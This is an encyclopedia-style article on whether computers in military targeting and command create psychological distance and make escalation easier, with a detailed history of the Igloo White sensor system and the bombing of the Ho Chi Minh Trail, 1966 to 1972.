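# Computers in military targeting and command: psychological distance from violence and the argument about escalation

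## What the argument claims, and the military computing behind it

Armed forces have used computers to track aircraft, choose targets and relay orders since the 1950s. For most of that time, critics have argued that the machines distance people psychologically from the violence they order, which makes violence easier to start, escalate or spread. The criticism took shape during the Vietnam War, when the U.S. Air Force used sensors and computers to help bomb the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos (Operation Igloo White). In those years Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned his own profession about such work. Today the criticism mostly concerns artificial intelligence (AI) software that proposes people and buildings to attack.

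Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one. The first is that operators and commanders feel less when they kill through a machine. Psychological distance, in this sense, is how remote the victims and the harm seem to the person who causes or orders it, whatever the physical distance. The second claim is that computing leads to diffusion of responsibility, in which a decision is spread over so many people and machines that no one feels answerable for it, or no one can be made to answer. The third, called the escalation argument here, is that computing in targeting and command makes states start, intensify or widen violence more readily. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A drone operator may lose sleep over a killing while her government, which risks no pilot, orders more of them. An officer may be held fully accountable for every strike in a war that a more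 cautious government would never have begun.

### The targeting cycle

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to learn what is happening and direct their forces. Targeting is the part of that work that leads to an attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing which weapons would work, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessing the result. Other armed forces divide it differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense the processes in several national manuals into four phases and note that in practice the phases overlap and loop back.

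For example, a commander's base might come under rocket fire every few nights. The objective is to stop the rockets. A surveillance drone films trucks that stop at a warehouse before each attack. This sensing step produces more footage than analysts can watch, so software can flag the few minutes in which a truck appears.

Analysts then have to determine whether the warehouse stores rockets or furniture. Software can compare its traffic with the traffic at known rocket stores. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar technique for people, in which someone becomes a potential target because data on his daily habits correlate with those of other suspects. In the American procedure, intelligence agencies check the evidence behind a proposed target, and the staff ask whether it still matters to the enemy's operations and whether an attack would comply with the law of war. Depending on the answers,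 the warehouse goes on the joint target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list.

The staff then rank the warehouse against the other targets on the list, such as a bridge or a radar station, and send the commander a single ranking. A program can produce that ranking. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such a program also affects which possible targets its users notice in the first place.

Before approving anything, the commander needs to know which weapon would destroy the warehouse and how many people next door it might kill. Software can help estimate both. The commander then approves all or part of the list, and crews fly the mission. Afterwards, analysts compare images from before and after the strike, using software if they have it, and watch whether the rocket fire stops. If the fire continues, planners attack the warehouse again or choose another target.

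Some targets turn up too late for this routine. Air forces handle them through a faster sequence, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 forecast by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, that it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Officers call the sequence the kill chain, and many writers use that name for the whole targeting cycle. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from 7 April 2003, when a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber changed course for the site at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. American soldiers captured Hussein alive eight months later, so either the report was wrong or he had left before the bombs fell.

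A decision-support system is software that sorts information, or proposes options or targets, while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the attack follows directly, whereas a person still has to believe a decision-support system's mistaken output and act on it. The distinction is not always clear, because crews can fire the American Patriot air-defence missile themselves or leave it in an automatic mode. A person may also fail to catch a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to report.

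The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that these tools must support human decisions, not hinder or replace them. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog, reports that militaries now use them mainly for planning, targeting and evaluating the effects of attacks. Blanchard and Bruun likewise find reported or near-term uses in every phase except the setting of overall goals, where AI support is still mostly an aspiration.

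### SAGE and WWMCCS

Militaries used computers for this work long before they used AI. In the 1950s MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network to defend North America against bombers. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and had aircraft that could reach the United States over the Arctic. A low-flying bomber could fly beneath the beams of the few, widely spaced American radars. The only remedy at the time was to place many radars close together, which required a system that could combine their reports while the bombers were still in the air.

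In SAGE, each radar sent its returns over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer, the AN/FSQ-7, merged the returns from several radars into tracks showing each aircraft's position and heading. Operators watched the tracks on consoles and used a light gun, a hand-held sensor, to give each aircraft an identification number, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes. The computer assigned interceptors to the hostile tracks, calculated a course for each, and corrected it as new returns came in. After the encounter the pilots reported back, and if any bombers had got through, the centre sent more aircraft or alerted missile batteries. In one trial, engineers linked the laboratory's prototype computer to the autopilot of a B-26, and the aircraft completed the interception under automatic control while its pilot watched.

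SAGE's first AN/FSQ-7 computer went into service in July 1958. By 1963 there were 24 direction centres, each with more than 100 operator stations. It is hard to say how well the system would have worked. In a test series over the winter of 1955–56, 50 aircraft attacked Boston, and 24 of the 62 interceptors sent up succeeded. Lincoln Laboratory reports a success rate of almost 100 percent by 1957, provided the number of interceptions stayed within the system's capacity. The system never faced a real bomber attack, and by 1963 missiles had become the main threat. Although SAGE was purely defensive, its operators worked in the way that later troubled critics, watching labelled symbols on a screen while pilots followed a computer's calculations.

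The second large system, the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), carried orders. The Pentagon set it up in 1962 to connect Washington with American forces everywhere. *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of the Cold War computing history *The Closed World*, quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who wrote that new electronics had made worldwide command from Washington practical and that officials wanted controls firm enough to prevent an accidental nuclear war. WWMCCS first served the Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber and missile force, and was then extended to conventional units. The Secretary of Defense approved the command centres at its core in February 1962, so the Cuban missile crisis that October cannot fully explain the system's origin, although DISA, the Pentagon's communications agency, calls WWMCCS a direct result of the crisis.

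At first WWMCCS was a loose collection of equipment that the Army, Navy and Air Force had each chosen for its own needs. After serious communication failures, the Pentagon tightened central management and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gave 27 command centres standard Honeywell computers with common programs so that they could exchange information quickly. Commanders Digest (1974), a Defense Department periodical, illustrated the result with a global alert ordered by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, which reached every major American command in less than three minutes.

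Such links let a president choose a bomber's targets as well as recall it. From 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his assistants ran the air war against North Vietnam from the Pentagon. *We Defend Every Place* recounts that they specified the exact targets, the weather in which missions could fly and even the qualifications of individual pilots.

### Three thresholds

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict or a widening of its area, parties or targets. It is inadvertent when nobody intended it, as when one side mistakes an exercise for an attack and fires. The escalation argument also covers the decision to fight at all. A computer system might lower the threshold for starting a conflict, intensifying it or widening it without changing the other two.

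Suppose two states dispute a border. One government crosses the first threshold, from dispute to armed force, when it sends a drone to destroy the other's outpost. It crosses another if it goes from two strikes a week to forty, even though the fighting is still over the same stretch of border. The war widens when that government bombs the enemy capital, attacks power stations it had previously spared, or draws in an ally.

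Evidence about one threshold of escalation does little to explain another. Software that finds targets faster may explain how two strikes became forty, but it hardly explains why there was a first strike. Whether force has increased also depends on whether one counts attacks, bombs or deaths, because an air force can double its strikes while killing fewer people with each.

### Five routes to more force

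Critics describe five ways in which computing could lower these thresholds. All five are hard to prove. A government that already means to fight will buy more computers, so heavy computing and heavy bombing may appear together without one causing the other. The useful comparisons are between similar disputes, or periods of the same war, in which the technology differed and little else did. Real crises are also rare, so researchers run crisis simulations, or wargames, in which people or programs play states in a confrontation and the organisers record their choices.

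Psychological distance is the route closest to the original complaint. Someone who would hesitate to kill a person in front of him may not hesitate when the target is a symbol on a map, and a commander may approve an attack on a screen that he would refuse if he had to watch it. Experimenters can test part of this by changing only how near or visible a victim is and counting how many people go on to do harm. Lasting distress among operators would be evidence against the idea that screens numb them. Neither finding would settle what states do, because that requires evidence that people who feel less also order more violence.

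Responsibility can become unclear even when the people involved still feel strongly about the violence. In the case of the warehouse, a programmer set the rule for what counts as suspicious traffic, an analyst passed on the match, a lawyer reviewed the file and a commander signed. If the building held only furniture, each can blame another. Blanchard and Bruun add that AI moves some targeting decisions back to the design stage, where developers choose general types of target long before an attack, and that the user may become a "passive approver" of what the system recommends. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that over-reliance on computational models could displace the judgement that the law requires when commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and could make such harm seem normal. Relevant evidence includes how many seconds approvers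 spend on each target, how often they reject one, and what happens to anyone after a mistake. Detailed computer logs that let investigators trace each choice to a named person would be evidence against a gap in accountability. Even if such a gap were proven, it would matter to the argument about escalation only if it made people approve targets more readily.

The third route, few losses of one's own, does not depend on a theory about the psychology of killing. A leader who sends unmanned aircraft instead of pilots does not risk having to account for dead or captured pilots, and may attack where he would otherwise have held back. This bears mostly on the first threshold. Surveys can measure whether the public supports a strike more readily when no soldier is at risk, but they do not show whether leaders order more strikes as a result. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how governments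 acted in similar disputes with and without unmanned weapons. If drones mostly flew missions that pilots would have flown anyway, this route would explain very little.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, worried about speed. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Wiener imagined in 1960 a machine programmed to win a push-button nuclear war. By following its rules, it might secure a nominal victory that humanity did not survive, and people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In a more ordinary version of this worry, two sides each shorten their targeting cycle because the other has done so, until neither has time to check a false report. This would mainly lead to inadvertent escalation. False alarms are the natural way to test the argument, by examining whether people caught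 the error because they had minutes to spare or would have caught it anyway.

The last route is a larger supply of targets. When analysts need days to prepare one target, their labour limits how many places an air force can attack. Software can remove that limit, and a commander with a long list and bombs in stock may keep attacking, or accept weaker evidence to keep the list full. The Air Force's own manual similarly warns that no target matters merely because it exists, and that targeting without regard to the commander's objectives turns into "target servicing", the matching of available weapons to available targets. A test of this route would compare the numbers of targets proposed, approved and struck before and after the software arrived, along with the standard of proof in each period. If crews, munitions or political limits had always limited the number of attacks, a longer list would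 make no difference.

### The opposing claims

Defenders of military computing expect the same features to lead to less violence. They first argue that computers give commanders better information. A commander who knows that a warehouse holds furniture will not bomb it, and one who can see a water main beneath the street may choose a smaller bomb or another night. Blanchard and Bruun report proposals to use AI to map critical infrastructure and so improve estimates of civilian harm. If the defenders are right, there should be fewer mistaken attacks and fewer civilian deaths per strike. Their argument would fail if commanders used the added precision to strike more often and in more crowded places, so that total harm rose.

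Defenders also claim that computers give commanders more time to decide. When machines sort the footage in minutes, people have the rest of the hour to think, and defenders say this time allows for restraint. Critics who fear speed disagree with them about how commanders use the time saved. Researchers can in principle observe whether the interval between a warning and a decision gets longer and staffs reject more bad targets, or the interval shrinks and the number of decisions per day goes up.

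The third claim is that leaders face less pressure to retaliate when their state loses a drone than when it loses an aircraft and its crew. No crew is killed when a drone is shot down, so a government that wants to let the matter drop can do so. If this is right, the record of shoot-downs should show milder responses to unmanned losses. But an adversary can make the same calculation and shoot at drones more freely than it would at pilots, so a fair test has to count the extra incidents as well as the milder responses.

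## The computer-directed bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1966 to 1972

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was the network of roads and paths in southern Laos along which North Vietnam sent supplies to its forces in South Vietnam. Trucks there drove mostly at night and under trees, so pilots had trouble finding them. In September 1966 McNamara, who wanted an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, ordered a barrier that would detect and stop this traffic. The Pentagon later abandoned the ground barrier across Vietnam, but the electronic system in Laos, later known as Igloo White, began operating on 1 December 1967. From November 1968 until the spring of 1972 it supported Commando Hunt, a series of air campaigns against the trail.

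Aircraft dropped sensors beside the roads, and other aircraft relayed the sensors' radio signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. The staff there interpreted the signals and passed targets to commanders, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*.

### From the sensor to the printout

Most of the sensors responded to sound or vibration. The Acoubuoy, a microphone and transmitter about three feet long, came down by parachute and hung in the treetops. The Air-Delivered Seismic Intrusion Detector, or Adsid, buried itself in the ground, leaving only an antenna disguised as a plant above the surface, and transmitted when a passing truck shook the earth. It was the most common model and the cheapest, at $619 in 1972. The more expensive Acousid detected both sound and vibration. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*,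 an official Air Force history, explains that when an Acousid reported a tremor, the staff could switch on its microphone by radio and listen for an engine.

F-4 fighter-bombers dropped the sensors in strings, usually of three to six, while flying straight and level at 550 knots. A camera photographed the ground at the moment of release, and the staff used the pictures to calculate where each sensor had landed, to within 40 to 60 metres. They needed these positions because an Adsid transmitted little more than its identity code, so the computer could locate a truck only by looking up the position of the sensor the truck had set off.

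The museum puts the number of sensors dropped in Laos at more than 20,000, of which 80 percent worked after landing. Far fewer were active at any one time because their batteries ran down within weeks. According to Caine's *Igloo White* (1970), a report that the Air Force kept secret at the time, the early equipment had enough separate codes for 837 sensors. New equipment raised the number of codes to 20,480, but the computers could handle only slightly more than 2,000 sensors.

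The sensors' transmitters were too weak to reach Thailand, so EC-121R aircraft, a military version of an airliner, circled at 16,000 to 18,000 feet and relayed the signals. The system lost 40 to 60 percent of the data at first, but about 17 percent by early 1969. Each aircraft carried 15 to 22 people. To expose fewer people to anti-aircraft fire, the Air Force tried a light aircraft that a controller on the ground could fly by radio. According to Nalty, a pilot still sat in it on every relay mission in case the radio link failed, and its engine failed so often that the Air Force gave up on replacing the EC-121R with it.

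At Nakhon Phanom, vibration signals went directly into the computers, which from the autumn of 1968 were a pair of IBM 360/65s. Sound went first to specialists, who listened to selected signals, examined their frequencies and typed in what they had identified. Every five minutes the computer printed a sheet showing each sensor's activity for each of the previous 40 minutes. A digit showed how many times the sensor had triggered in that minute, up to six. If a listener had identified the source, a letter replaced the digit: T for a truck, A for an aircraft, V for voices.

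An analyst then looked for sensors in a string that had triggered one after another, which meant that something was moving along the road. He calculated its speed from the delay between sensors and estimated the size of the convoy from how long the activity lasted. He also drew on his knowledge of the terrain and of how particular sensors behaved. In November 1969 the Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that ran these air operations, compared the analysts' counts with those of airmen who had seen the convoys. Caine reports that the numbers were very close, though the analysts had a slight tendency to overcount the largest convoys.

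### The worm and the predicted position

In November 1969 the Air Force began Commando Bolt, the operation that came closest to bombing by computer. Three men ran it from a balcony in the control room at Nakhon Phanom. An intelligence officer watched the sensors, an experienced fighter pilot talked to the aircrews, and an enlisted technician kept the log and told the other control centres about the strikes.

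The staff had already chosen strike points along the road and worked out their coordinates for loran, a navigation system that fixes an aircraft's position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from ground stations. When a string of sensors began to trigger, the two officers discussed whether the signal was real. They might check it against other sensors or ask a specialist to listen. If they believed it, they called up a map of that stretch of road, on which a trace called the "worm" moved at the speed the computer had calculated. The screen also showed when the trucks should reach each strike point. The worm marked the trucks' predicted position, which could be wrong if a driver stopped or changed speed.

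The pilot on the balcony then radioed a strike point and a time to an approaching F-4. Its crew entered both into a small onboard computer, which gave them the course, height and speed needed for the bombs to burst as the trucks arrived.

A truck that covers the 1,320 feet between two sensors in one minute is traveling at 15 miles an hour. If the strike point is two and a half miles ahead, the screen shows a predicted arrival in ten minutes. If the driver then slows by a tenth, ordinary bombs timed for that arrival would explode 1,320 feet ahead of him. But the F-4s usually dropped cluster bombs, which scattered bomblets over an area about 3,000 feet long and 2,200 feet wide, and he would still be just inside that area.

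Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, defended this choice of weapon at a Pentagon briefing in February 1971. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) quotes him as saying that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". The sensors detected only sound, so aircraft had to cover the whole zone where the trucks were expected to be, an area of about 150 acres. A villager inside it was in as much danger as a driver. The weapon was also poorly suited to trucks. Nalty writes that the fragments were too light to do much damage except to radiators, tyres and fuel tanks. Navy and Marine crews carried 500-pound bombs, which could demolish a truck but only with a nearly direct hit.

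Commando Bolt often failed for simpler reasons. On some nights trucks moved when no aircraft were available, and on others aircraft circled but no trucks passed the sensors. Bad weather also hid the results of strikes. By mid-January 1970, according to Caine, nobody had been able to see what 64 percent of the fast jets' strikes had hit.

### How much of the bombing the computers directed

*We Defend Every Place* describes a more automatic system in which the central computers could also control the release of the bombs, so that a pilot might only sit and watch the jungle explode, and in most cases no American ever saw the target. In the procedure that Caine and Nalty describe for 1969–70, by contrast, a man at Nakhon Phanom spoke to the crew by radio, and a computer in their own aircraft helped them aim. The critical account relies on press articles from 1971 and 1972 and on later books,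 so it may describe a later arrangement. The two official accounts are better evidence for the period they cover in detail.

The accounts also differ on speed. *We Defend Every Place* says the whole process, from signal to explosion, normally took no more than five minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that strike aircraft might arrive within five minutes if circumstances warranted it. In the far south of Laos the system could be much slower. In a May 1970 test there, described by Nalty, the warning from Nakhon Phanom reached the airborne controllers an average of 13 minutes after the last truck of a convoy had left the sensor string.

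Those controllers worked in a C-130 transport fitted out as a flying command post, and for most of the campaign they, rather than the staff at Nakhon Phanom, directed the aircraft. The surveillance centre had its own strike controllers during the first Commando Hunt campaign, from late 1968 to April 1969, but it commanded only some of the aircraft over the trail. Afterwards it mainly supplied intelligence. In the next dry season it controlled strikes only in Commando Bolt, the most computer-directed form of attack. Crews in that operation received credit for 1,052 trucks, about a tenth of the 10,032 claimed that season.

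Sensors also contributed to attacks less directly. If a string of sensors near a road junction began detecting trucks just after sunset, the trucks had probably spent the day nearby, and analysts could propose that place as a target for the following day. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins* says the centre also used its stored data to forecast the times and routes of later convoys. Caine thinks the system contributed most to the choice of truck parks and storage areas as targets. It supplied about 39 percent of the targets attacked in the first campaign. It contributed less to finding moving trucks. Caine reports that sensors helped locate 15 percent of the trucks attacked, and that there was some sensor information for about 25 percent of the trucks destroyed or damaged.

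Crews of the AC-130 gunship, the deadliest aircraft against trucks, mostly found their own targets, using a low-light television camera, an infrared detector and a device that picked up the ignition systems of petrol engines. Forward air controllers, airmen who found targets and guided other aircraft to them, searched the roads through night-vision scopes. When the Seventh Air Force surveyed 159 aircrew and staff officers after the first campaign, 56 percent named visual reconnaissance as the main influence on their planning and 27 percent named the sensors. The claim that Americans usually did not see what they bombed fits Commando Bolt's loran strikes well but is exaggerated for the campaign as a whole.

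### False alarms and decoys

Seismic sensors could not distinguish trucks from other things that shook the ground. Wind, thunder, rain, bombing and animals all set them off, and Air & Space Forces Magazine specifically mentions frogs. At Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base where the sensors were first tested in battle in early 1968, American air strikes and artillery produced so many signals that analysts could not log them all and had to devise ways to screen them out. A later sensor detected electrical signals from engines, but it sometimes registered lightning as a truck and could not detect diesel engines.

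Sound helped analysts sort these cases but introduced other errors. An acoustic sensor picked up noise from every direction and from up to a kilometre away, so an analyst who did not know the roads might put the source in the wrong place. Radio interference could also put voices from elsewhere on the channel. Colonel Lee Burcham, chief of targeting at Nakhon Phanom, recalled tapes on which the speakers might have been ground crew at an American air base in Thailand, or the Saigon police.

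The North Vietnamese soon learned to mislead the system. They destroyed sensors, drove animals along the trail and, according to *We Defend Every Place*, played recordings of truck engines. Several accounts mention bags or buckets of urine. These could have fooled only the "people sniffer", a chemical device that detected sweat and urine, and Caine's detailed inventory of the sensors in use up to the end of 1969 includes only seismic and acoustic types. *We Defend Every Place* also mentions sensors shaped like animal droppings. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the project dropped a similar idea after learning there were no dogs on the trail.

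It is hard to say how many bombs fell on empty road. *We Defend Every Place* mentions "countless tons" but gives no figure. The Seventh Air Force compared the analysts' truck counts with convoys that airmen had seen. This showed that the analysts counted real trucks well, but not how often they reported trucks that did not exist.

Other decoys were meant to fool pilots visually. Nalty describes dummy truck parks, with vehicles made of wood and canvas, that were visible from the air but not so obvious as to look suspicious. The defenders also put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks. When gunfire ignited the fuel, the glare blinded infrared sensors, and the crew might report another truck destroyed.

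### Counting the trucks

The Seventh Air Force claimed that its attacks had destroyed or damaged about 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Few people outside its headquarters accepted the totals. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted them by about 30 percent, and that the latest annual figure exceeded the embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent, a proportion that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary.

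During the 1969–70 season, the Air Force checked the claims by flying reconnaissance jets at dawn over places where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The other 96 claims were not necessarily false, since crews may have reported the wrong coordinates and the North Vietnamese may have dragged wrecks into the jungle before the jets arrived. But the Air Force did not lower its totals in response.

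Another check is to compare the claims with the size of the fleet. Caine estimates that about 1,300 trucks were in Laos during the first campaign, with some 275 on the road at any moment of the night. To hit the claimed 6,000, aircraft would have had to hit the equivalent of the entire fleet more than four times in about five and a half months, which was possible only if North Vietnam was replacing or repairing its trucks very quickly.

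Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that it may have been doing so. He found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He concludes only that there is no gross discrepancy that would immediately discredit the claims, and that they are a reasonable basis for discussion. His finding weakens the embassy's objection, because a country that keeps importing trucks can lose more in a year than it owns on any one day. But imports would also have risen if North Vietnam had been enlarging its fleet or replacing trucks worn out by bad roads, so the comparison is compatible with the Air Force's figures and with considerably lower ones.

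The cost per truck depends heavily on which count is right. *We Defend Every Place* puts the cost of Igloo White near $1 billion a year. For the 20,000 trucks claimed in the 1970–71 season, that comes to $50,000 each. If the CIA and the DIA were right to remove 75 percent of the claims, 5,000 trucks remain, at $200,000 each. The chapter's own figure is $100,000 per truck, and it values a truck and its load at a few thousand dollars at most.

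Neither result measures what the sensors achieved. The claims include trucks that were only damaged and trucks that gunship crews found without the sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the published figures do not show how many kills resulted from sensor reports. Caine's estimate of about 25 percent applies only to 1968–69. If the share was the same two years later, the cost per truck hit with the sensors' help would be four times as high, between $200,000 and $800,000. But the sensors also located supply dumps, which a count of trucks leaves out.

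The CIA objected to the "numbers game". In its view the only useful measure was whether communist forces in South Vietnam could still fight when they chose, and by that measure the bombing was at most an inconvenience. Officials who shared this view believed that 10 to 15 truckloads a day were enough to sustain the fighting, and that no air campaign was likely to stop so few. General David Jones of the Seventh Air Force disagreed, believing that shortages of food and ammunition, caused in large part by the bombing, had prevented another major offensive in 1969. The North Vietnamese were short of supplies that year, although Nalty observes that their losses in the previous year's offensive must also have contributed. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the trail without the sensors detecting them. Nalty's overall judgement is close to the CIA's.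 He blames the jungle, North Vietnamese resilience, gaps in American knowledge of the roads and the limits of the technology.

American operations along the trail also drove about 13,000 civilians from their homes, according to an Air Force estimate that *We Defend Every Place* regards as conservative.

### What the operators saw and heard

The staff at Nakhon Phanom saw very little of what they helped to destroy. A convoy appeared to them as a row of digits, perhaps with a letter T, or as the worm on the map. *We Defend Every Place* describes young soldiers in air-conditioned comfort who directed the destruction "as if playing a video game". It also quotes a technician as saying that the Americans had wired the trail "like a drugstore pinball machine". Air & Space Forces Magazine traces that remark to an Air Force officer quoted in *Armed Forces Journal* in 1971, who went on to say that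 the enemy used to have darkness and trees to hide in, and now had nothing. He was boasting about how well the system found trucks. The pinball image fits the critics' idea of psychological distance, but it is one man's remark, and the video-game comparison is the writer's own.

The way headquarters counted the dead is better evidence of distance, because its analysts inferred most deaths from the bombs dropped. Seventh Air Force analysts concluded that air strikes had killed 20,723 people during the first Commando Hunt campaign. Nobody could go and look for bodies, so the analysts assumed that 5 percent of the 85,900 soldiers entering southern Laos had died, which gave 4,295 deaths. They calculated the other 16,428 from the number and type of bombs, the area each bomb covered, and the number of people needed to drive a truck, man a gun or work in a depot. Nalty calls the result "an exercise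 in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the headquarters later stopped producing such estimates.

Listening to the microphones brought the victims closer, but the men at the screens in Nakhon Phanom could not do so directly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The crews of the relay aircraft could and did. Caine's report says that audio specialists in the same building as the screens checked signals for the men watching them, so some people there were listening too. The person who watched the worm was usually not the one who heard the truck, but they worked together, sometimes on the same convoy.

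Listeners could clearly hear people on some of the tapes. On one, a North Vietnamese sergeant tells a soldier to climb a tree and fetch a sensor's parachute, because he wants the cloth to make a dress for his girlfriend. On another, which the Air Force played to a Senate committee, men chop down a tree to reach a sensor, and they scream as it falls on them. The writer Paul Dickson heard a recording from a truck park, in which an engine idles for several minutes. Then a man shouts, drivers start their trucks and sound their horns, and a jet comes in, followed by a quick series of explosions. A few surviving trucks drive away, and then anti-aircraft guns open fire.

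These recordings are evidence against the idea that the system reduced everyone on the trail to a symbol, but they do not show that hearing people made anyone less willing to bomb them. Listening was part of targeting, and voices were especially useful because they could reveal footpaths and camps, which the Air Force found very hard to locate by other means. Burcham wanted to be sure that the speakers on the doubtful tapes were North Vietnamese or Lao before an attack. In none of these accounts are the listeners asked what they felt.

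Unlike the analysts, the crews who dropped the bombs could be shot at. The Air Force lost 56 aircraft in the first campaign, most of them to anti-aircraft guns. Crews who bombed loran coordinates through cloud might see no more of a convoy than the analysts did. Gunship crews faced the same guns but watched the trucks they fired on. In January 1969 four AC-130s were credited with 28 percent of all the trucks reported destroyed. If seeing less of the target led airmen to destroy more, one would expect the gunships' share to have been smaller. But a gunship could circle over a truck and keep firing, and a jet that dropped its bombs on a coordinate could not, so the difference may have had nothing to do with what the crews felt.

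## Did computers make the Vietnam War easier to widen?

The electronic barrier in Laos began as a plan to reduce bombing. The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since March 1965, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, but troops and supplies were still coming south. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, wrote to his friend John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, suggesting a 160-mile barrier across Vietnam and Laos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Fisher had in mind minefields, barbed wire, ditches and fortified posts, with a defoliated strip on either side. None of this needed a computer. If the barrier stopped the infiltration, the United States could stop bombing the North.

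The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed the idea of a fence. They estimated that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions and could last four years. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, later wrote that no fence would be foolproof unless soldiers covered it with fire. McNamara went ahead anyway and asked Jason, a group of academic scientists that had advised the Pentagon since 1959, to look into a fence across the infiltration routes, along with warning systems, night-vision devices and other equipment.

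### What the Jason scientists proposed

Forty-seven scientists took part in the study and gave McNamara their results on 30 August 1966. They found that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry, and most of its weapons came from abroad, so bombs could destroy little that mattered to the war. They also saw no way to work out how much more bombing would achieve Washington's aims, or whether any amount would.

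Their alternative appears in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's leaked history of the war. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a booklet by antiwar scientists at Berkeley, reprints long extracts. The plan had one zone against people on foot, about 100 kilometres by 20, and another against vehicles, about 100 by 40. In the first, aircraft would scatter small mines over the valleys and slopes to stop the North Vietnamese from opening new trails, and microphones would pick up the explosions when someone tried to cross. On the trails already in use, a denser pattern of sensors would locate groups of soldiers, and aircraft would attack them with cluster bombs and more mines. In the second zone, sensors every mile or so along the roads would detect trucks. Crews in patrol aircraft were to monitor the signals day and night; the large computers in Thailand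 came later.

The scientists estimated that the barrier would use 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 sensors and 500 strike sorties each month. That is an average of more than 3,000 mines per square kilometre every month across the two zones, which covered 6,000 square kilometres. Mines and cluster bombs accounted for most of the yearly cost of $800 million. The scientists described the zone against foot traffic as virtually unpopulated, which was part of its appeal, but the barrier they proposed as a substitute for bombing was itself a very heavy use of force.

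They also expected the North Vietnamese to adapt by clearing mines, deceiving the sensors and bringing up more anti-aircraft guns. The Americans would then have to keep adding better weapons in what they called a "battle of the barrier", and both sides might intensify the fighting in Laos. If the barrier worked, the North Vietnamese might send men and supplies through Cambodia instead, which might move some of the war there.

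Marvin Goldberger, a Princeton physicist who was Jason's chairman at the time, gave his reasons in a 1972 interview with the Berkeley scientists. He said that by 1966 he regarded the American role in the war as completely immoral. He hoped the barrier would replace the air war, greatly reduce civilian casualties and let American ground troops leave or withdraw to enclaves around the towns. He thought the fighting might then shrink until the *New York Times* reported it only on page 34, and the war might gradually end. He was speaking six years later to people who were accusing him, but the study had already made its case against the bombing in 1966. Donald Glaser, who had worked on that case, told the same interviewers that he now thought the study had been "a con job", because the government had used the scientists' technical work and ignored their advice.

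### The bombing moves to Laos

McNamara appointed a general to build the barrier on 15 September 1966, before the Joint Chiefs had sent him their evaluation. In October he told President Lyndon Johnson that the barrier would be persuasive evidence that America's only aim was to protect the South. Marines began building the ground section across Vietnam in the summer of 1967, though they strongly disagreed with the idea. In January 1968 commanders diverted its sensors to the defence of Khe Sanh, and work on the line never resumed. Only the section in Laos survived, and it relied on aircraft to stop trucks.

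At first the sensor system added to the bombing, because Rolling Thunder continued for eleven months after the sensors began operating. After Johnson halted it, the United States shifted its air effort to the Ho Chi Minh Trail. In one sense Fisher got the exchange he wanted, since the sustained bombing of the North stopped for most of the next four years. But American aircraft bombed Laos much more heavily, and the United States resumed bombing the North when North Vietnam invaded the South in the spring of 1972.

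American crews had been attacking traffic in Laos since December 1964, three years before the surveillance centre opened, so the sensors were not the reason the air campaign began. The 1968 halt to bombing in the North then freed more aircraft for Laos. In the first campaign after the halt, most targets came from sources other than the sensors. But the system did give officials a reason to expect results. McNamara had told Johnson that sensors would pinpoint the bombing in the Laotian section. Without that promise, he would have found it harder to defend an air campaign in Laos after concluding that the one in the North had failed.

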